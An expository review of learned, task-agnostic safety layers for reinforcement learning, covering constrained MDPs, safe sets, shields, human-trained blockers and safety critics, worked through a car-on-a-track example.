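# Learned, task-agnostic safety layers for reinforcement learning

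## What a separate safety layer is and what it must do

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its task policy is the rule that learns from this reward and proposes an action in each situation. Errors that are tolerable in a video game can be intolerable on a road or in a power plant. One way to guard against them is to add a safety layer, a separate component that learns from other data which actions lead to failure. It blocks, replaces, adjusts or penalises those actions when the task policy proposes them.

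Because the layer is trained without the task's reward, it might work for any task in the same environment, so researchers call it task-agnostic. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of these components in robotics, gives the practical motive: a single policy that is both safe and good at its task is hard to find, and the search starts over with every new task. With a separate layer, engineers would need to solve the safety problem only once.

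### States, actions and rewards

Theorists describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number r(s, a), the reward. The move from s to s′ is a transition, and its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, never on the path that led there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return,

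E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

In a simple example, a car moves along a straight track of numbered cells. Its state is a pair (x, v), where x is its position and v is its speed, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the car changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying within 0 to 3, and then moves forward by its new speed. The car fails if it reaches cell 10 or goes beyond it. An episode may start from any state in which the car can still stop before cell 10.

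Suppose the task is to reach cell 9 quickly, with a reward of −1 for every step until the car gets there. From a standstill at cell 0, the fastest plan is to accelerate throughout, which takes the car through cells 1, 3 and 6 to cell 9 in four steps. It arrives at speed 3, so even if it then brakes, it crashes at cell 11 one step later. A car that brakes from cell 6 onwards passes through cell 8, reaches cell 9 on the fifth step at speed 1, and stops there. The plan that crashes earns a total reward 1 higher than the safe plan because it reaches cell 9 one step sooner.

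### Putting safety into the task policy itself

The simplest remedy is a large negative reward for failure. In the car's deterministic world, any penalty bigger than one step's reward is enough. This is harder when outcomes are random. Suppose a shortcut saves one step, worth a reward of 1, and crashes with probability p. Under a penalty of C, the shortcut raises expected reward whenever pC is less than 1, so at C = 1000 the agent still gains by accepting a crash risk of one in two thousand. A larger penalty lowers the crash risk worth accepting to save time, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

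In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki add that whoever sets the penalty does not know how likely failure is under the resulting policy. They also doubt that one number should combine performance and failure. For a chemical plant's controller, the return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to subtract a penalty for an explosion from that yield when people may die.

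Their alternative treats the probability of ever entering an "error state" as a second quantity beside the return, and caps it. This is a case of the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formalism of safe reinforcement learning. Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent must

maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. If the cost is 1 when an episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and nothing discounts it, the expected cost is simply the probability of failure. The designer can now say "at most one per cent" and mean it.

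The two methods are more alike than they seem. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts with the policy of least risk and gives the return more and more weight until the risk in some state exceeds the cap. They show that when risk and return have the same discount factor, each weight has the same optimal policies as a penalty of some fixed size, so the algorithm in effect searches for the right penalty. They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid where 21% of moves slip in a wrong direction, with risk capped at 13%. The least risky policy had an average value of 0.442, only slightly below the 0.46 of the policy that ignored risk. The policy that ignored risk exceeded the cap in two more squares than the least risky one.

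A budget is a problem because it constrains only an average. In the car example, every plan that reaches cell 9 in four steps crashes, and every plan that avoids a crash needs at least five. If the allowed failure probability is 0.01, the best policy therefore holds speed 3 at cell 6 with probability 0.01 and brakes otherwise. Its mean arrival time is 4.99 steps, and it wrecks a car once every hundred trips on average. This is correct optimisation, because the budget permits some crashes and an optimiser will use that allowance whenever doing so improves its objective. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that optimal policies for constrained problems generally involve randomisation, as this one does.

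*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection in general terms, that a policy can stay within its expected-cost budget and still fail catastrophically on rare individual runs. How much that matters depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues find a small failure probability acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for driving, partly because the worst driving events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

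### Avoiding failure with probability one

Oh and colleagues replace the budget with a flat prohibition. Let F be the failure set, the set of all failure states. The agent maximises its return only over policies for which

Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for every t ] = 1.

Formally this is a budget of zero. In practice it requires a different mechanism, because a component that only detects states in F always acts too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The car at (7, 3) has the same problem. If it brakes, it reaches cell 9 at speed 2, and if it brakes again, it reaches cell 10. The car has not yet failed at (7, 3), but the state is doomed because no sequence of actions can save the car.

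The agent must stay inside a set smaller than the set of all non-failure states. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has an action that keeps it in the set whichever possible transition occurs. The safe set, Ω, is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state.

For the car one can find Ω by elimination. There are 40 states with x between 0 and 9. Strike out those from which every action leads straight to failure: (8, 3), (9, 3) and (9, 2). Then strike out those from which every action leads to failure or to a state already struck out, which removes (7, 3). A third pass removes nothing, so 36 states are left. They are exactly the states with

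x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9.

The second term is the braking distance. A car at speed v that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … cells before it stops, which is 3 cells from speed 3 and 1 cell from speed 2.

Control engineers get the same result from a recursive equation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, write it, for systems without randomness, as

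V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where l(s) is the present distance to failure, negative once failure has occurred, and s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is then the narrowest margin the agent will ever have from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible, and the safe set is wherever V is zero or more. With l = 9 − x, the car's solution is V = 9 − x − v(v − 1)/2. At (5, 3) that gives +1 and at (7, 3) it gives −1, although the present margin at (7, 3) is still two cells. Wang and colleagues solve the continuous version for a simulated vehicle on a race track and find the same shape: the safe region draws in from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

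A safe action is one that is certain to keep the agent inside the safe set:

A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow a in s lies in Ω }.

For the car, a new speed v′ is safe if x + v′(v′ + 1)/2 ≤ 9, so the permitted speed depends only on position.

| Position x | Highest new speed that is safe | Highest current speed that is not yet doomed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 3 |
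| 7 or 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

At (5, 3) the new speed must be at most 2, so braking is the only safe action. If the car holds its speed, it reaches (8, 3), which is doomed. In 24 of the 36 safe states every action is safe, so a layer has something to forbid only in the other 12.

A perfect layer is a function φ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. For every state s in the safe set it meets two conditions:

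1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever a is.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The first condition rules out misses (unsafe actions that the layer allows), and the second rules out false alarms (safe actions that it rejects). Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because a layer that always brakes satisfies the first and leaves the car standing at cell 0. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A perfect layer is an ideal, useful mainly for theory. Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy that trains and runs beneath one can reach the same long-run return as the best policy that never fails.

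Requiring a layer to avoid failure with probability one makes sense only if there is a limit on what the environment can do. Suppose the car's brakes fail at random, with probability one in a thousand at each step, and the speed then stays as it was. Ten such failures in a row are extremely unlikely but possible, so every moving car now has some chance of reaching cell 10. The safe set shrinks to the states with v = 0, and the perfect layer never lets the car start moving. Hsu and colleagues accept this explicitly and treat a safety guarantee as applying only within an operational design domain, the driving industry's term for the conditions under which a system has to work. Where no such limit is available, a designer has to tolerate some small probability of failure, as layers that learn from data mostly do.

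### Two tasks, one layer

If the same car's task is instead to stop at cell 6, a good policy starts from rest at cell 0, drives through cells 1, 3 and 5, reaches cell 6 at speed 1 and then brakes to 0. All these actions are safe, so a perfect layer changes none of them. When the task is to reach cell 9 quickly, the layer rejects the proposal to hold speed 3 at cell 6 and makes the car brake, which delays it by the one step calculated earlier.

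The same layer intervenes for one trained policy and stays idle for the other. If a half-trained policy for the stopping task proposed to hold speed 3 at cell 6, the result would be the same, because the inequality that defines the safe set depends on position, speed and the location of the failure, not on either task's reward.

Oh and colleagues state that one computation of the layer serves any number of task policies as long as the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. If the failure moves from cell 10 to cell 8, or the brakes weaken, the table above is wrong for every task. A task can also conflict with the layer itself. For example, no policy can deliver a parcel to cell 10 while the layer filters its actions, because the layer keeps the agent out of that cell.

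### The parts of a layer

In the car example, the rules of motion are known and the safe set can be written in one line. Usually neither is true, so a safety layer has to approximate the exact calculation. A learned layer has four parts, and the difficulties discussed later can be grouped fairly well by the part they come from.

A learned safety layer is built from records of states, actions and outcomes, with failures labelled. The designer uses these records to train a detector that scores how dangerous a proposed action is. For the car, a good detector would reproduce the quantity x + v′(v′ + 1)/2 and flag any action that takes it above 9. A detector trained only on crashes, which has learned to recognise cells 10 and up, would fail to flag the fatal decision at (5, 3).

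The layer also needs a rule for changing the actions its detector flags. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing designs either leave the proposed action unchanged or override it.

The last part is a fallback policy, whose only purpose is to avoid failure. For the car, it is "always brake". Control engineers divide the layer in the same way but use other names. Wang and colleagues list a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. Learning adds the examples to this list.

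A layer can guarantee safety only in states from which its own fallback policy would succeed. For example, a fallback that holds the car's speed for one step before braking can rescue a car travelling at speed 3 from cell 3 but no longer from cell 6. A layer built on it therefore has to step in earlier and will reject actions that a better fallback would have made harmless. Poor fallbacks thus produce false alarms, even when the detector assesses them accurately. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this weakness by using reinforcement learning to train an additional backup policy, which extends protection beyond the region that the hand-designed policies cover.

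### From risk estimates to learned layers

Geibel and Wysotzki took the first step by separating risk from reward. Their definition of risk refers only to error states, so it is independent of the task. The risk estimates their agent learns are less independent, because they assume that after each action the agent will follow its current policy, which comes from a weighted mixture of risk and return. If the task changes, the estimates still describe the policy learned for the old task.

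*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) came closer to a separate component. To let an agent explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging it, the paper proposed a "safety function" that judges each action before it is executed and a "backup policy" that returns the plant to familiar states. It also drew distinctions that the subject still needs. Damage occurs in a fatal transition. In a supercritical state, no policy can guarantee that damage will be avoided. In a critical state, some policy still can, but at least one available action is wrong. On the track, (7, 3) is supercritical and (5, 3) is critical.

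Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine whose combustion chamber starts to hum at high output. The agent can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever the level is above 0.5, and once it is loud the agent may not be able to reduce the fuel fast enough. They ran one experiment with a hand-written backup policy and another with one learned from 324 transitions supplied by a teacher. Neither run caused a fatal transition during exploration. The learned backup was weaker, so the agent rejected actions earlier than necessary and explored less. Even so, the better of two learning methods produced a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166 from either run's data. This is encouraging, but the simplified turbine has only two state variables and three actions. The safety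 function may also be hard to reuse, because Hans and colleagues define damage as a reward below a threshold, which ties safety to the reward signal.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) removes that link completely. It starts from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds". From this and a coarse model of the environment, an algorithm works out every situation in which the agent can still keep to the specification, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. A "shield" then forbids an action only if it could lead out of those situations. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when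 the level is above 93 litres. This limit is not in the specification but follows from planning three seconds ahead.

A shield is about as close to a perfect safety layer as its model allows, and it doesn't depend on the task. More recently, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) derives a layer that intervenes only when the task policy would violate a temporal logic specification. Alshiekh and colleagues need an abstract model that covers everything the real environment might do, and they prove their guarantees only for environments that conform to it. Such a model is easy to write for a water tank, but not for a robot hand turning an object over in its fingers.

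Learned safety layers try to remain independent of the task, as a shield does, without needing a model. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) set out to learn "task-agnostic models of safety" in one setting and apply them while the agent learns new tasks. They observe that neither Geibel and Wysotzki nor Hans and colleagues had tried to transfer learned safety to a different task or environment. Their method uses a safety critic, which learns to estimate the failure that will follow an action, and needs only a signal indicating whether the current state is a failure. The critic infers from subsequent events which states make failure unavoidable, so nobody has to specify them.

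The critic needs failures to learn from before it can make that inference. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had already objected that Geibel and Wysotzki's method requires the agent to visit error states repeatedly to estimate the risk, and that these states are car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

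## Where examples of unsafe behaviour come from

A detector learns from records of safe and unsafe behaviour. Safe records accumulate whenever the agent runs, but unsafe ones are harder to get because someone usually has to let the agent fail. Much of the work on learned safety layers is therefore about getting unsafe examples more easily or doing without them.

### Failing where failure is cheap

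A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, and the program can label it automatically because it tracks the position of every object. Srinivasan and colleagues train a safety critic in a pre-training environment where failures are tolerable, then use it to protect the agent in environments where they are not.

Oh and colleagues tested their layers in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The learner receives more than 40 numbers describing the robot's situation, but no equations of motion. They trained the fallback policy and the detector there by trial and error. To their knowledge, no other model-free method can approximate the whole safe set at that scale.

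If no simulator exists, the agent can learn one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter that trains on simulated runs inside a learned model of the environment. A run stops early if a measure of lost information exceeds a threshold, which limits how much the filter learns from unreliable predictions. Failures during these runs happen only inside the model, but the model can't be much better than its data. If the car on the track has never gone faster than speed 1, any prediction of how it brakes from speed 3 is extrapolation.

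Designers can also start from failures in old logs, as the Recovery RL method does, or train a second agent to cause failures. Simulation, however, is inadequate for some tasks. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

### A person who blocks the action

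Saunders and colleagues instead put a person between the agent and the environment. At each step this overseer looks at the state and the proposed action. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The program stores every state and action with a label for whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate these decisions. Once it does well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

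This method doesn't require any failures to happen, because the unsafe records describe failures that were about to happen. But the overseer must recognise them in time. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. On the track, a person who steps in only when the car is about to enter cell 10 would be too late, because failure is already unavoidable at (7, 3).

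They tested the method on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the authors oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

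Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, agents with the Blocker still died, but the rate fell from one death per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, and the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to the network gradually forgetting what it had learned about a bad outcome once it no longer encountered it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. A blocking layer therefore has to stay in place after training.

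The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not learned from. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different architectures and learning algorithms, and by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a detector does not have to depend on one agent's reward, although the rule the Blocker had learned was very simple.

### Why failures run out

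Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

The overseer's total time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was a little over four hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose from 166 to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and the researchers expected agents of that time to need perhaps 100 million frames to find all the ledges. Watching those frames would take a person at least a year. The researchers concluded that the method,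 as they had implemented it, would not scale.

The general problem is class imbalance, where one kind of example vastly outnumbers the other. It gets worse as the agent improves, because a competent agent rarely fails. If one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe, a detector that labels every action safe is 99.999% accurate but misses every catastrophe. False alarms also become a problem. A detector that catches every catastrophe but wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions would raise fewer than two false alarms per catastrophe at the early Pong ratio, and about a thousand at the later ratio.

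For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave catastrophic and safe examples equal total weight in training. They recommend starting with a low threshold, which produces many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. Reweighting gives the few recorded catastrophes more influence in training, but it doesn't add examples of kinds that nobody has recorded.

Two of their other suggestions address the formula directly. An agent could seek out catastrophes early on, which lowers ρ, or the overseer could take breaks and return only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar states. The second idea is partly circular because, as they acknowledge, the program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and a program that reliable would already solve much of the original problem.

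*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a scheme by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which people train a classifier of unsafe states, and the classifier hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most human-guided reinforcement learning systems still rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent, with human takeover as the last resort.

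Records of operator takeovers are a problematic source of training data for a task-agnostic layer. Operators take over when exploration becomes unsafe, but also when it becomes unproductive, which depends on the task. A detector trained on all takeovers would therefore learn some of the old task as well as what is dangerous. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by having the overseer block only actions that would be unacceptable under any circumstances, however badly the agent was playing.

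### A few recorded crashes

*DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) is designed to work with very few examples. It keeps a set of safe runs and a set of runs that ended in an unsafe state, so each run is labelled by its outcome. At each step it compares the agent's path so far with both sets using dynamic time warping, which measures how similar two sequences are even if one runs faster than the other. If the path is more similar to the unsafe runs, it ends the episode before the next action and gives the agent the lowest reward that the task allows.

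They tested this on three simulated tasks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a double pendulum that the agent has to balance. With 50 runs in each set, one version of the filter cut the crash rate of a standard agent from 64% to 11% on the hopper and from 40% to 13% on the walker, and rewards went up. With ten runs per set, the crash rates were 16% on the hopper and 14% on the walker.

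On the pendulum, the same version raised the crash rate from 14% to 22%. With a different learning algorithm, the rate rose from 47% to 58%. Another version cut pendulum crashes to 1%, but it stopped the hopper so early that the agent earned a reward of 1 instead of about 3,500. A designer therefore has to find the right version for each task, which Correia and Alexandre say may take some trial and error.

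Because of that search, the method requires more than "ten demonstrations" suggests. Correia and Alexandre considered 576 ways of making the comparison and chose among them by replaying the training of an ordinary, unprotected agent. The demonstrations also came from training an ordinary agent, and on a real robot they would have been crashes. Correia and Alexandre call the method task-agnostic because it can be added to any algorithm and used on any task, but they did not test whether one set of demonstrations works for two tasks in the same environment.

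### Inferring what experts avoid

An observer who knows the task's reward can also infer which behaviour is unsafe by watching experts who never fail. If an expert passes up an easy gain, something probably forbids it. On the track, for example, an expert trying to reach cell 9 quickly brakes at cell 6, although holding speed 3 would save a step. The observer can infer that holding speed there breaks some rule.

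*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this idea to find a constraint that several tasks share. The method generates trajectories that obey the known dynamics and treats them as unsafe examples, alongside the expert's safe ones. It then uses optimisation to look for a forbidden region consistent with both. Nobody has to carry out the unsafe trajectories, but the method needs a model of the dynamics to compute them.

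Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace this calculation with reinforcement learning. Their motivating case is a kitchen, where a robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and where the owner may never think to say so. Let J(π, r) be the total reward that policy π can expect, J(π, c) its total cost under a candidate constraint c, and π_E the expert's policy. The learner must

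maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c.

The algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that is at least as safe as the expert, whichever candidate is the real constraint. It alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under the current guess at c no higher than the expert's. Then it picks a new c, the one under which the policies so far look worst compared with the expert. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the real constraint is among the candidates, at least one of the constraints found along the way yields a policy that earns no less reward than the expert. That policy's cost under the real constraint exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with more rounds.

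The proof is about the policy and doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the real constraint. Usually several constraints explain the same behaviour. The expert on the track might be obeying "never enter cell 10", but the rule "never hold speed 3 for two steps running" would produce the same drive. That second rule would slow the car needlessly on a longer track, and it would also let the car hold speed 2 at cell 8 and crash. A third explanation is that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Kim and colleagues observe that earlier methods often learn constraints like this, which are far too cautious to be useful for a new task.

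Their remedy is to observe several tasks at once. The expert who stops at cell 6 doesn't reveal which states are dangerous, because the fastest way to do that task is already safe. But this expert passes through (5, 2), which the other expert never visits, and so shows that this state is safe.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The learner was given expert runs for ten tasks with different start and goal positions, but not the locations of the walls. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

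This is the most direct attempt here to learn a constraint that belongs to the environment rather than to a task, but it requires strong assumptions. The physics and the constraint must be the same in every task, and the learner must know every task's reward. Identifying the constraint completely takes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must be what limits the expert in each one. Even the small track has 100 such pairs. Kim and colleagues consider complete identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, the learned constraint works well on average, though it can still fail on a particular task.

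The experts in these experiments were programs trained with the true constraint, and learning from them is easier than learning from people. The method also has to train policies under wrong guesses about the constraint, and those policies may well violate the true one. So although the method doesn't require the expert to fail, the learner still needs a simulator or some other place where it can fail without harm.

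### Learning without visiting unsafe states

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that even safety critics must learn from unsafe transitions before they can estimate risk. They want the agent to stay inside the safe set throughout training. Their agent collects data with a behaviour policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is random enough to explore but that they assume never leaves the safe set. This policy may be a hand-written controller with added randomness, or a network trained to imitate a dataset of safe runs.

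An agent that has never seen a failure has no evidence that any action is bad, so it may give an untried action too high a value. Lim and colleagues counter this by tying the learned policy to the behaviour policy. In the version for a finite set of actions, the result is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return of action a, λ sets how strongly the agent must stick to familiar behaviour, and π_b is the behaviour policy with a small chance of every action mixed in. The method makes unfamiliar actions less likely but does not rule them out. If an untried action is a thousand times less likely under π_b than a familiar one, the agent is still more likely to choose it when its estimated return is more than about 6.9λ higher.

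Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems, FrozenLake (a grid of 16 cells with holes in the ice) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). On FrozenLake, it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same data. On the version of CartPole with discrete actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most rival methods failed or were unstable. It did poorly in the most restricted CartPole settings, which they attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

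The method's safety comes almost entirely from the assumption about the behaviour policy, which the paper calls "primarily conceptual". Someone must already have a controller that stays safe or a dataset free of unsafe transitions, and filtering a dataset that way requires the same labels as before. Lim and colleagues also concede that a policy imitating safe data may stray outside the safe set, so they don't let that version act during training. The proposal is attractive where someone has a cautious controller and wants a better one. It doesn't replace a learned safety layer, because it doesn't produce a detector that can distinguish unsafe actions from untried ones.

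### Wrong labels

All of these methods work less well if the labels are wrong, and a few errors can matter a great deal. When an early Blocker for Road Runner failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 it was trained on. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower.

Someone could also introduce such errors on purpose. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) studies this for algorithms that learn a safe policy from a fixed dataset. Its simulated attacker adds runs of bad behaviour, sets the recorded cost of every step to zero and gives the runs a high reward, so that dangerous driving looks harmless and well rewarded. The poisoned runs made up 5% or 15% of the data. The damage varied widely between algorithms. In one attack on a navigation task with 5% poison, one algorithm's policy had a cost of 208 and another's had a cost of 31.

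Their repair continues training on the clean records while pushing the estimated cost of the poisoned ones above the safety limit. This brought the two costs down to 8.9 and 17.5. With one of the algorithms, the repair took 5 to 10 minutes per task, compared with roughly two to five hours for retraining from scratch. But it works only if somebody has already identified the poisoned records, which is the harder job. Once they are identified, retraining on the rest is also an option, so the repair only saves computing time.

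Making an agent forget can itself be dangerous. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023), which studies how to remove the influence of a whole training environment, reports that collisions in an aircraft-landing task tripled after unlearning with either of its two methods. It attributes this to the agent also forgetting critical features of the environment.

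## Estimating whether an action will lead to failure

A classifier that recognises only failure states reacts too late. On the track, it would not flag holding speed 3 at (5, 3) until the car had passed through (8, 3) and crashed. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker avoided this problem because a person labelled the fatal actions directly. When the records label only failures, the detector must infer which earlier actions led to them.

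### Passing the failure signal backwards

Srinivasan and colleagues do this with a safety critic, in a method they call SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, then follows some policy, and fails T steps later, with T infinite if it never fails. The critic's score is

Q(s, a) = E[ γᵀ ],

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, separate from the one applied to the reward. A failure that has already happened scores 1, and an action that never leads to failure scores 0.

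If s is a failure state, T is 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise the agent moves to a new state s′, from which failure is T − 1 steps away, so the score is γ times the expected score there. Let I(s) be 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. The two cases then combine into

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. This has the form of the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate return, with failure in place of reward.

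The equation is also a training rule. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards it. Suppose γ is 0.7 and the car always brakes after the action being scored. The critic first learns that cell 10 scores 1. The next round of updates gives braking at (8, 3) a score of 0.7, and the round after that gives holding speed at (5, 3) a score of 0.49. Braking at (5, 3) keeps its score of 0, because the car then comes to rest at cell 8. The critic therefore scores the fatal action at (5, 3) higher than the safe one, even though the car is still two steps from the crash.

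### Who acts afterwards

These scores depend on the car braking afterwards. Suppose the records come from a policy that accelerates whenever it can. If this car brakes at (5, 3), it moves to (7, 2), accelerates again and hits cell 10 one step later, so braking now scores 0.49, the same as holding speed. Even far from danger, the scores are high. From a standstill at cell 0, setting off scores 0.7⁵, about 0.17, and waiting for one step scores 0.7⁶, about 0.12. With SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, the critic would reject both.

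The records of an agent that is still learning include the behaviour of every policy it has had so far, starting with one that was almost random. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of this data can become too pessimistic, because risky actions often follow cautious ones in the records. But the data must include some risky behaviour, because the critic needs examples of failures to learn what causes them.

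Their answer is to evaluate the critic under a policy that the critic itself constrains. If π is the agent's policy and ε is the threshold, the constrained policy is

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The constrained policy chooses among the accepted actions in the same proportions as π. At (7, 2), accelerating scores 0.7 and holding speed scores 0.49, so the constrained policy can only brake. The score for braking at (5, 3) then falls to 0. This is also the more useful score, since a layer in place now will still prevent reckless actions at the next step.

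Pre-training repeats a loop:

1. The agent explores with its unconstrained policy in an environment where failures are tolerable. It improves this policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that favours varied actions as well as high reward. A failure ends the episode.
2. The agent runs a few episodes with the constrained policy. It looks for actions that score just below the threshold, because these tell the critic most about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.
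3. The algorithm updates the critic on a small store of these recent episodes.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran the loop for 50,000 steps in a simple navigation task and for a million steps with a simulated hand that turns a cube. The loop produces a policy for the pre-training task and a critic for later tasks.

The implementation differs from the theory because, according to the paper's appendix, the constrained policy collects the episodes but the next action a′ in the training rule comes from the unconstrained policy. At the start of training, the critic predicts that most actions will fail, and evaluating it under its own constraint led it to reject most of the safe actions that would have earned reward. Using the unconstrained policy for a′ probably brings back some of the original pessimism. It also makes the scores depend on a policy that was learning the pre-training task, which is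 a milder form of the problem with Geibel and Wysotzki's risk estimates.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with a perfect critic, the constrained policy's discounted probability of failure stays below ε. One assumption is that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. The car example violates this assumption at (8, 3), where every action leads straight to a crash. Without randomness, the assumption would rule out doomed states, which are the reason a detector has to look ahead. The proof is therefore weak evidence for the method's safety, and the experiments matter more.

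### How the discount and the threshold interact

A low score can mean that failure is unlikely or that it is far away. With γ = 0.7, a certain crash ten steps ahead scores 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. A 4% chance of crashing at the next step gets the same score. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.05, so both actions are allowed. With a threshold of ε, the critic rejects an action that makes a crash certain in n steps only if γⁿ > ε, or equivalently n < ln ε / ln γ.

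| Discount γ | Score of a certain crash 10 steps ahead | Furthest certain crash rejected at ε = 0.1 | Furthest certain crash rejected at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 6 steps | 8 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 21 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 229 steps | 298 steps |

A short horizon does no harm if the agent can still avoid the crash later. A car that can stop in three steps doesn't need to brake ten steps before a wall, and its score will rise as it gets closer. Whether the horizon is too short depends on the time between the last chance to avoid a failure and the failure itself. On the track this is at most three steps, so every fatal action scores at least 0.7³, or 0.34, and the critic rejects it. If a heavily loaded ship needed more than ten steps to stop, the critic would accept the action that makes a collision unavoidable and start rejecting actions only when none of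 them could prevent it.

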